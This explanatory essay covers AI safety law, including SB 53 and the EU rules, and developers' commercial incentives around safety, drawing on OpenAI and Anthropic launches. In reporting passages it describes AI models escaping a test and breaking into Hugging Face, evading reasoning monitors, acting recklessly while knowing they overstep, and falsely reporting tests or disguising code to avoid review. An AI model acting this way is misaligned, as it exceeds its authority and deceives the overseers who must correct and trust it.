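*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document the law requires. The framework committed the company to assess each new model for four risks (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, and none of their system cards mentioned the tiers.

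OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said the new document explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. Under the older policy, it had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no category for loss of control, and OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment that July.

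On the facts Forlini reports, the accusation looks strong. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under that framework. OpenAI could answer that it assigned tiers privately, which might satisfy the first duty but hardly the second. No court has ruled on this. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, not SB 53, on its first page.

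The case also shows that developers have a perverse incentive to make vague promises. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the choice of rules is "totally up to" the companies, which then have to follow them. OpenAI exposed itself by promising something specific enough to check. A competitor that promised only to "assess relevant risks appropriately" would be much harder to catch. Lawyers advising a developer on its next framework will presumably notice this. The ten required topics limit how much they can leave out, but not how vaguely they can write.

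The ban on misleading statements may similarly discourage developers from discussing catastrophic risk, because saying little is the safest way to avoid misleading anyone. The good-faith exception should reassure a developer that reports its honest view, but a cautious legal department may still prefer silence in interviews and blog posts, where the law doesn't require the company to say anything.

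### A legal minimum can miss the main event

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Their conclusion is understandable because the law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

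The EU's rules reached further. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the incident under the AI Act, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. OpenAI notified the AI Office. A September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

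After the break-in, a company in OpenAI's position could truthfully have said that it had filed every incident report California required, but that would have been no reason to feel reassured. Outsiders also can't easily check such statements, because California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

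Compliance also does little to set a developer apart. If every large developer must publish a framework, customers learn nothing from the fact that one of them has. Before 2026, customers could infer something about a company's priorities from its decision to publish one. Now a developer that wants credit has to make a claim about quality by pointing to what it does beyond the minimum, such as getting better test results or allowing more outside scrutiny.

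Another drawback is that safety staff may spend less time on risks that carry no legal penalty. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a worker has several tasks and the employer rewards only the measurable ones, stronger rewards can pull effort away from the rest. The same could happen to a safety team of fixed size. If the team faces a fine for a missing document about weapons risks but none for a browser agent that leaks email, it will tend to put the documents first. It is unclear how large this effect is at AI companies. The OpenAI dispute suggests that it isn't automatic, since OpenAI seems to have put more work into the assessment it chose than into the one the law required.

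### Rules and safety cases

A regulator can reduce box-ticking by asking for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain adopted the method for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Each operator had to identify the major hazards on its own platform and explain to the regulator why its controls were adequate, rather than only follow detailed rules about equipment.

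For the browser agent, a fixed rule might allow at most 1% of attacks in a standard test to succeed. Anyone can check compliance, but attackers will soon invent methods that the test doesn't contain. In a safety case, the developer would have to argue for three claims, any of which a critic could challenge: that its test attacks resemble real ones, that the classifiers will catch most of what the model misses, and that an attacker who gets through can do only limited damage.

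Safety cases can become mere paperwork too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe. An AI developer writing about its own product has at least as much reason to assume the product is safe. A safety case works only if the regulator has the expertise to find the weak step in its argument and the power to reject it.

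SB 53 requires neither a fixed level of safety nor a full safety case. The EU Code comes closer to requiring a safety case because the developer must justify accepting the remaining risk. A developer with a safety case can honestly say why it believes its model is safe enough. This is more informative than saying that the model met a fixed standard, but harder to fit into a launch post.

### Avoiding rules and changing them

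The descriptions covered so far respond to existing law. Yew and Judge instead study how companies use safety techniques to influence which rules apply to them. They build on work by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing programs and copyright, and described how software can reduce the burden of law on the software's makers. Wu distinguished avoidance, which makes an existing law harder to apply, from change, which secures more favourable law in future.

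End-to-end encryption is one of Yew and Judge's examples of avoidance. Meta promoted it for Messenger as a matter of privacy, safety and security, but it also prevents Meta from reading the messages, which saves the company the cost of handing them over when police or regulators ask. Similarly, when the EU consulted on its draft AI Act, Google argued that developers should prioritize privacy-enhancing techniques, and noted that this would make it difficult to demonstrate compliance with the draft's dataset requirements or to give authorities direct access to the data.

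The companies cite the testing of AI models as an example of what is still changing. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that methods for evaluating risks and capabilities were "nascent" and that the government should put its efforts into maturing them. Anthropic used the same word in its 2024 argument about California. According to Yew and Judge, this kind of argument directs regulators towards voluntary commitments and makes the companies the technical authorities on their own safety.

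The factual claim was reasonable, since tests for dangerous abilities were immature in 2023 and 2024. But a developer that argues these tests are too immature to support a law should accept that they are also too immature to support a confident public assurance that a model is safe.

Yew and Judge acknowledge that the techniques may still protect people. Encryption keeps criminals out of private messages whatever Meta's reasons for adopting it. A regulator can accept the encryption and still ask what other evidence the company will provide.

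SB 53 partly supports this analysis, because the law centres on the companies' own frameworks. However, it also bans misleading statements and can be enforced by a prosecutor, which is not normally true of self-governance. If the frameworks were meant to prevent binding law, they failed, though they may have helped to make it milder.

### When a weak rule makes the product less safe

A weak safety rule can lower safety if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using a model with a regulator and two companies. One company, the generalist, builds a general-purpose AI model, and the other, the specialist, adapts it for a field such as medicine.

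The regulator moves first and announces minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The companies then bargain over how to split the revenue. Next, the generalist brings the technology to safety level $\beta_0$, and the specialist raises it to a final level $\beta_1$. Either can walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety, and the profits are

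$$U_G = \delta r \beta_1 - c_0 \beta_0^2, \qquad U_D = (1-\delta) r \beta_1 - c_1 (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$$

for the generalist and the specialist. Here $r$ is the revenue per unit of final safety, $\delta$ is the generalist's share of it, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ set how expensive safety is for each company. The squares mean that each additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

In an invented example, $r$ is 4, both cost factors are 1, and the split is fixed at half each. Each company then earns 2 for every unit of final safety and pays the square of what it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, because adding more would cost it more than it would earn. The final safety level is 2, and each company makes a profit of 4 − 1 = 3.

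Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.6, which is below the product's current level of 2. The generalist realises that the specialist must reach 1.6 even if it receives a model with no safety work. The generalist therefore adds none and collects 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, which is more than 3. The specialist pays for all the safety work and still makes a small profit, so it stays, and the final level drops from 2 to 1.6.

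| Minimum levels | Generalist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Specialist 3 | 0.55 | 3 | 5.70 | 0 |
| Generalist 1.5, specialist 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety here, but the generalist takes all the specialist's profit by doing just enough to keep that company in business. With suitable minimum safety standards for both, safety rises and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each company already wanted the other to invest more, and the law makes a commitment to do so credible.

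Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring occurs in a wide range of settings if, without regulation, the generalist would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit. In one of their examples, with three specialists, a safety minimum that applied only to the specialists reduced safety in two of the three fields.

SB 53 and the EU Code's safety chapter apply to the generalist, so they don't create the conditions under which the model predicts backfiring. The risk is greater when a hospital or bank must meet security rules but its AI supplier doesn't have to. The supplier might then do less about hidden instructions and tell customers that their own compliance programmes will handle the problem. However, the model assumes that a regulator can measure safety as a single number and enforce a minimum perfectly. SB 53 sets no such number, so the model's favourable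 result for regulating both companies may not apply to it.

### Does safety advocacy raise rivals' costs?

Because the companies in this model can gain from regulation, a developer's motives for supporting it are open to question. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which a company gets the government to regulate in its favour. He also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state legislation that he said was hurting start-ups.

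A law that raises every developer's costs may still benefit a large company if it drives away enough small competitors. Suppose the law costs each developer $5 million a year in staff and paperwork. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, and 10% for one that takes in $50 million.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that hurting start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company would prefer a uniform federal standard to differing state laws.

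The reply about SB 53 is largely right. Lawmakers amended the bill to limit the framework duty to large developers, according to a California State Assembly committee document. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report, disclose critical incidents and avoid misleading statements, but few start-ups can afford to train one. The full cost falls on competitors such as Google and OpenAI, which can easily pay it. The argument about customers is weaker, because a start-up is a customer if it builds on Claude but a competitor if it trains its own large model.

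OpenAI faced the same suspicion in August 2026, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53 a month after its models had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. An expert cited in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thinks the request may be partly sincere but could also protect OpenAI's lead. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that has borne such costs has a commercial reason to want its competitors to bear them too.

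That reason doesn't make the proposal bad. Monitoring models during testing would address the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, and GovAI, which doesn't sell AI models, recommends closing much the same gap. Lawmakers can't observe a company's motives, but they can see who would pay and what harm the rule would prevent. They should be more suspicious of a proposal whose costs fall mainly on small developers that pose little risk.

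Sacks thinks Anthropic wants burdensome law, whereas Yew and Judge think companies use safety work to steer governments towards voluntary standards. A large developer's ideal law might fit both suspicions, by requiring procedures that it already follows and that new competitors would find expensive. SB 53 largely requires procedures that large developers already follow, but because of its revenue threshold, it probably does little to raise new competitors' expenses.

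## Presenting safety as product quality

A developer can also tell customers that a safety feature makes its model better to use. Customers have reason to pay for the feature when they would otherwise suffer the harm themselves. A company that connects an agent to its email wants one that won't forward confidential messages to a stranger. The same company gains almost nothing from a model that refuses to help make nerve gas, because the company would never request that help, and it is slightly worse off each time the model refuses an innocent chemistry question.

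### Who suffers the harm

The most a buyer should pay for a safety feature is roughly

$$W = s(H_0 - H_1) - F$$

where $H_0$ and $H_1$ are the expected harm per year without and with the feature, $s$ is the share of that harm that falls on the buyer, and $F$ is what the feature costs the buyer in delays and wrongly blocked requests.

Suppose attackers plant 100 hidden instructions a year in pages that a company's agent reads, and each one the agent follows costs the company $2,000. If a new model follows 1% of them instead of 10%, the expected loss falls from $20,000 to $2,000. The company bears all of this loss, so $s$ is 1. If the protection doesn't slow the agent down, it is worth up to $18,000 a year to the company.

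Now suppose a classifier that blocks weapons requests prevents $5,000 a year in expected harm to the public for each customer, but also blocks $1,000 worth of that customer's legitimate work. Society gains a net $4,000, but $s$ is close to 0, so $W$ is about −$1,000 and the customer would pay to remove the classifier. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality. Even a customer who is very worried about weapons has little reason to pay for the classifier, because buying from a careful developer doesn't stop an attacker from using a careless developer's model.

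Many harms fall partly on the buyer and partly on other people. If a hospital's agent leaks patient records, the patients suffer most, but the hospital also faces fines and lawsuits. Privacy and liability law can therefore create demand for safer models without regulating the models themselves.

Developers treat some safeguards as a burden on the buyer. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, only to approved partners. OpenAI plans to give cybersecurity defenders less restrictive safeguards on its model GPT-6 Astra. For these customers, fewer safeguards make a better product. Anthropic acknowledged in the Fable 5 launch post that its strict classifiers would frustrate some users.

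A developer in this position can at least reduce $F$. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a risky request, the older, weaker model Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic calls this a far better experience than a refusal. The fallback makes the safeguard less annoying, but the buyer still doesn't get Fable 5's answer.

### What launch posts advertise

OpenAI relied heavily on presenting safety as product quality when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, calls the model "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". An aligned model acts as its developer and users intend. 9to5Google quotes OpenAI describing the benefit to customers: "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

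OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, promotes the model partly with results from a test based on an embarrassing failure at the company within the previous two months. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and the company then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether it attacks anything beyond its authorised target. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards customers normally get, while Astra never did.

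The post also compares Astra with competitors on OpenAI's internal test of safety in computer use, where lower is better. Astra scores 2.4%, Sol scores 22.0%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 9.5%. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke bad behaviour and ran all the models without the extra protections it gives its own customers. This setup seems fair to the competitors, although OpenAI designed the test itself.

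It makes sense to present these results as a capability, because an agent that deletes files or makes unauthorised purchases harms the person who deployed it. But a customer deciding how closely to supervise Astra should also read OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published separately with the model. It reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is good progress, but it suggests a smaller improvement than the drop from 48% to zero.

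Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 mainly promotes the model's capability. The payments company Stripe reported that the model had changed a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team over two months by hand. The long section on safeguards is mostly about misuse. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards on many different requests. Anthropic also said that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

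In the summary of the model's 319-page system card, Anthropic reported several things that a reader of the launch post would miss.

| Model | Subject | Launch post | Technical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Staying within limits | No overreach in the test based on the break-in | About half as many serious flags as Sol in a large simulation |
| Astra | Hidden instructions | Not in the main text | Much more resistant than Sol |
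| Astra | Monitoring its reasoning | Harder than with Sol | Sometimes evades OpenAI's monitors when told to |
| Fable 5 | Misaligned behaviour | Low, similar to Opus 4.8 | Sometimes reckless or destructive, with internal signs that the model knows it is overstepping |
| Fable 5 | Hidden instructions | Not mentioned | Mythos 5 has the best result yet on an outside benchmark |
| Fable 5 | Conversations about suicide and self-harm | Not mentioned | Some responses worse than before |
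| Fable 5 | Helping to build rival models | Not mentioned | Deliberately weakened answers, without telling the user |

The companies disclosed some bad safety news and left out some good news. OpenAI admitted in its launch post that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Both companies left out good results on resisting hidden instructions, although such instructions are a danger to customers themselves. Anthropic had advertised this resistance for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Neither company explained the omission. They may have worried that praising a model's resistance to hijacking would remind customers that hijacking happens, or they may have given the limited room in a launch post to coding scores because those sell better.

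Some of the omissions matter to particular buyers. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the responses about self-harm by changing the standing instructions the model receives in the Claude app. A business that builds a counselling app on Fable 5 writes its own instructions, so it can't assume it gets the fix.

The system card also lists mistakes the model made while working for Anthropic. The model falsely reported testing work from start to finish, and once tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Customers suffer the consequences of mistakes like these, and a manager would want to know about them before delegating work.

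A system card can also change after launch. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's card that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. A customer who relies on a safety score should check which version of the test produced it.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Even if a harm falls on buyers, they will pay more for a safer product only if they can tell it is safer. The economist George Akerlof explained this problem in 1970 with the example of used cars, where "lemons" are bad cars that look like good ones. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer a price that reflects average quality. This price may be too low for the owners of good cars, who then leave the market. Average quality then falls, which lowers the price buyers offer.

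Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how people choose in such a market for AI. They recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

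Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems in the pool were lemons. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and lemons were right 15% of the time. The researchers replaced the pool after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it.

Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw a test accuracy for each system, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. This partial disclosure resembles a launch post with a high benchmark score that may not carry over to the customer's work. A final group of 30 people had nine lemons and one good system to tell apart, but they also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good one with certainty.

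An unreliable accuracy label can still make delegation worthwhile. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, which earns 16.5 coins per decision. When six of the ten systems are lemons, picking one at random earns 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins on average, so people do better alone. But four of the six systems with a high accuracy label are good, so picking at random from those six earns 4/6 × 27 + 2/6 × 4.5 = 19.5 coins on average.

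| Lemons out of ten | Good systems among those labelled accurate | Coins gained from the labels, per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 36.4 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 23.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 8.0 (could be chance) |

The gain of 36.4 coins is a little more than one extra correct answer in ten. With the labels, people delegated about as often as before, but to better systems. Without labels, participants were also slow to learn what kind of market they were in. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

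Most surprisingly, the fully informed group delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to AI, even though they could see which system was good. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins, or nearly a fifth less, than if they had delegated everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may be overconfident, prefer to stay in control, or distrust AI even with full information. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the group had only 30 people.

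This suggests that a developer could use a simple, honest quality label to win customers from worse competitors, but the label may not persuade hesitant people to use AI at all. The result applies only to harms the buyer feels. In the experiment, "quality" meant accuracy and data quality, and a wrong answer cost the participant a few cents. The study did not test whether people would choose a system less likely to help someone build a weapon, and it provides little evidence about that choice because only the participant lost anything.

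### What buyers pay for safety

The experiment also fixed the price of AI, so it doesn't show how much more people would pay for a good system. Studies of other markets give some idea. Erlei and colleagues cite certification experiments in which buyers paid considerably more for quality that a credible outsider had verified, and studies in which customers moved to cleaner restaurants once hygiene grades became easy to see. But most such evidence comes from comparatively simple products. A score for resisting hidden instructions is harder to understand than a hygiene grade because it depends on which attacks the tester used.

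How much people will pay for privacy also depends on whether they already have it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers gift cards and offered them a swap. About half of those who started with an anonymous $10 card kept it when they could have had a $12 card linked to their name, but only about a tenth of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. If businesses behave similarly, they will object more to a developer removing a protection than they would have praised it for adding one.

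AI companies' list prices are weak evidence of the value of safety. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both launched at $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $50 per million output tokens, although one has more safeguards. OpenAI charges the same for Astra. Customers couldn't freely choose between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the equal prices don't show that customers valued the two models equally. A safer model may still earn more by attracting more customers or more work from each one. The launch of Fable 5 gives some evidence of how customers react when a safeguard inconveniences them.

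### Thirty days of customer data

Some businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which an AI company doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it required 30 days of storage for all business use of the model, including through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Nothing changed for consumers because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

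The company's reason was that some attacks only become visible across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A classifier that checks each prompt without storing it may label the successful one harmless, while a system that can compare the prompts is more likely to detect the attempt. The same applies to an espionage campaign split into small, innocent-looking tasks.

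The technical argument is plausible, but most of the benefit goes to potential victims of attacks, while the burden falls on banks, hospitals and law firms with strict rules about who may hold their data. The safeguard has a low $s$ and a high $F$, and customers were wary of it. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*, Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 the next day while its lawyers studied the terms. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned buyers that safety monitoring and potential government visibility were now "adjacent concepts".

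OpenAI and other rivals still offered zero data retention. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, from Constellation Research, calls Anthropic's policy "a big unforced error". It quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who predicted that Anthropic would change its position because "they'll see it in the revenue".

Anthropic changed its position around the start of September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that Anthropic designed with more than 100 business customers, many of whom had struggled with the storage requirement. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software still searches the data for signs of misuse, but it sends warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything.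 Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, and it let eligible customers use Fable without data retention until the system was ready.

Anthropic also made a better argument to buyers for the new system. It said that some of the misuse it had detected involved stolen customer credentials, which are hard to spot without monitoring. A bank, for example, would want to know if a thief was using its account. The June launch post had offered business customers little in return for their data beyond fewer false alarms. By September, Anthropic was presenting much the same monitoring as a security service, with endorsements from customers who said it let them use AI in more sensitive work.

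The redesign may protect outsiders less. Warning the customer works well against a thief or an agent that has gone wrong, but badly if the customer is planning the attack. Anthropic reduces this risk by choosing which organisations are eligible and by keeping the classifiers that block dangerous requests as they arrive. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day storage also remains the default for newer models, including Fable 5.2 from November.

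It is hard to tell how much revenue the original policy cost. Anthropic announced the new safeguards alongside Fable 5.1, and Axios reported that it also cut the price of reusing already processed text by 75%. Any later rise in sales could have come from the lower price, the better model or the softer terms. OpenAI offered zero data retention for Astra but was testing a way to strengthen safety monitoring while preserving customers' privacy, which suggests it saw a similar problem.

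### Answers that the model secretly weakened

The other controversial term was in the system card but not in the launch post. Anthropic had trained Fable 5's safeguards to detect requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one. The model would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* quotes the original wording, which lists methods such as changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

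Its stated reason was that Fable could speed up competitors whose models pose similar risks but who may lack comparable safeguards. The terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the safeguard would enforce that ban against the people most willing to break it.

Within hours, researchers found the passage about covert capability limits in Claude Fable 5's system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism from people who usually disagree with one another. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible cybersecurity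 and biology filters were frustrating but consistent with the company's views. He accepted those filters but objected to the limits hidden in the system card.

The secrecy undermined the claim that the product was reliable. A customer can use another model if one openly refuses, but a customer who is quietly given a worse answer may spend days looking for a mistake that Anthropic introduced. The great majority of customers were never affected, but even they could no longer be sure whether a bad answer was unintentional.

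Anthropic apologised the next day, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's fuller explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so the developer has to take time to make it robust. By hiding the safeguard, Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and launch sooner with few false alarms. This is a real engineering advantage, but it depends on customers not knowing about the safeguard, and Anthropic had described it in a public document.

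Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. Since then, Opus 4.8 has openly answered requests that the classifiers flag as frontier model development, as it does for cybersecurity and biology. The company warned that customers might see more false alarms as a result. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this whole category of restrictions.

### Do these policies serve safety or the business?

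Ben Thompson, the business analyst who writes Stratechery, thinks they serve both. He made his argument in June, shortly after a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. He starts from the danger that AI models become interchangeable because cheaper competitors copy the leading ones. To keep making money, he argues, an AI company needs a direct relationship with users, which means replacing the software companies that have it now.

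Thompson argued that to do that, the company needs better models, and that data from real work is the most valuable material for improving them. The 30-day rule gave Anthropic such data. Anthropic promised not to train on it but kept access to it, rather than, for example, storing it with a third party. Thompson suspected that if few customers left, Anthropic would eventually start using the data. He saw the hidden limits as evidence that Anthropic doesn't think anyone else should be building frontier models.

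Thompson thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe they are the only ones who take the dangers seriously enough, and that this belief lets them adopt profitable policies with a clear conscience. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for its users and is often right.

The September change counts against his argument about data. The data Anthropic gained in June came from businesses that had zero data retention, and it has since offered eligible ones a way to hold their data themselves. That would be a strange concession if Anthropic had mainly wanted training material, but it made the concession under pressure from customers, so it doesn't prove what the company wanted in June. Anthropic says it has never trained on business data without explicit permission and never will. The new system also weakens the company's original case a little, because if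 monitoring works just as well on data the customer holds, Anthropic didn't need to hold it.

Thompson's argument is stronger for the limits on rivals. Anthropic said it was worried about developers without adequate safeguards, but its classifiers detected a kind of work regardless of how careful the developer was, so a rival with excellent safeguards would have received the same weakened answers. The measures appear under one heading in the system card as "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic could reply that it can't judge a company's safety practices from its prompts, and that it also worries about the overall pace of AI development, whoever is responsible.

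Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, whose objection applies to that reply. Howard said that Anthropic still allows itself to use its top model for frontier AI research, so the frontier keeps advancing and the imbalance of power grows. The system card supports the factual part of his objection, since it describes Anthropic's staff using Mythos 5 in their own research.

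## Warning that a model is dangerous

Developers often justify a safeguard by describing the harm their model could do without it. Such a warning also promotes the model, because evidence that a model can do harm is evidence that it is capable. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks, both as a warning and as promotion. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, cited the score to explain why the model had earned OpenAI's most serious rating for cyber risk. On September 3, OpenAI listed the same score in the opening of its launch post, next to Astra's results in mathematics and reasoning.

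It is hard for a company to warn that its model can break into programs without also advertising the model's coding ability. To break into a program, a model has to read a lot of code, work out what it does and plan many steps ahead, and customers pay for coding models that do exactly this. A reader can therefore believe the warning and still not know why the company published it. Warnings can also affect competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how a competitor may respond to one by speeding up its own research.

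### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text in fluent English. The company published only a version about a twelfth of the full size because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news articles, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. News outlets ran headlines calling GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

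OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing, so the delay could not have stopped a determined group for long. The fear may still have been sincere, since nobody knew in February what people would do with the model. But the episode gave sceptics an example of a company announcing a danger, getting a lot of attention and then releasing the model anyway. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the researchers behind GPT-2.

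### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make it generally available. The GPT-2 warning had forecast what people might do, whereas Anthropic could point to specific results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

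Under Project Glasswing, organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic started with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price at which Fable 5 later launched.

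The announcement also worked as an advertisement. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its strong coding and reasoning, and cited the highest scores of any model yet on a range of coding tests as evidence of that strength. It said it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class at scale, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

### The charge of fear-based marketing

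Some readers were suspicious from the start because they couldn't check the claims. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that it was unclear what part humans had played in finding the flaws.

Later in April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" on a podcast. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety concerns to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

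The $100 million in Altman's joke was the value of the free use that Anthropic was offering during the preview period, not a price that customers were paying. But companies often use free trials to win customers, and Anthropic planned to charge these ones later. Altman had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor's model, though this doesn't make him wrong.

### What the tests and the partners found

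Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Tom Quinn, a technology journalist, emphasised that the institute couldn't determine from these tests whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

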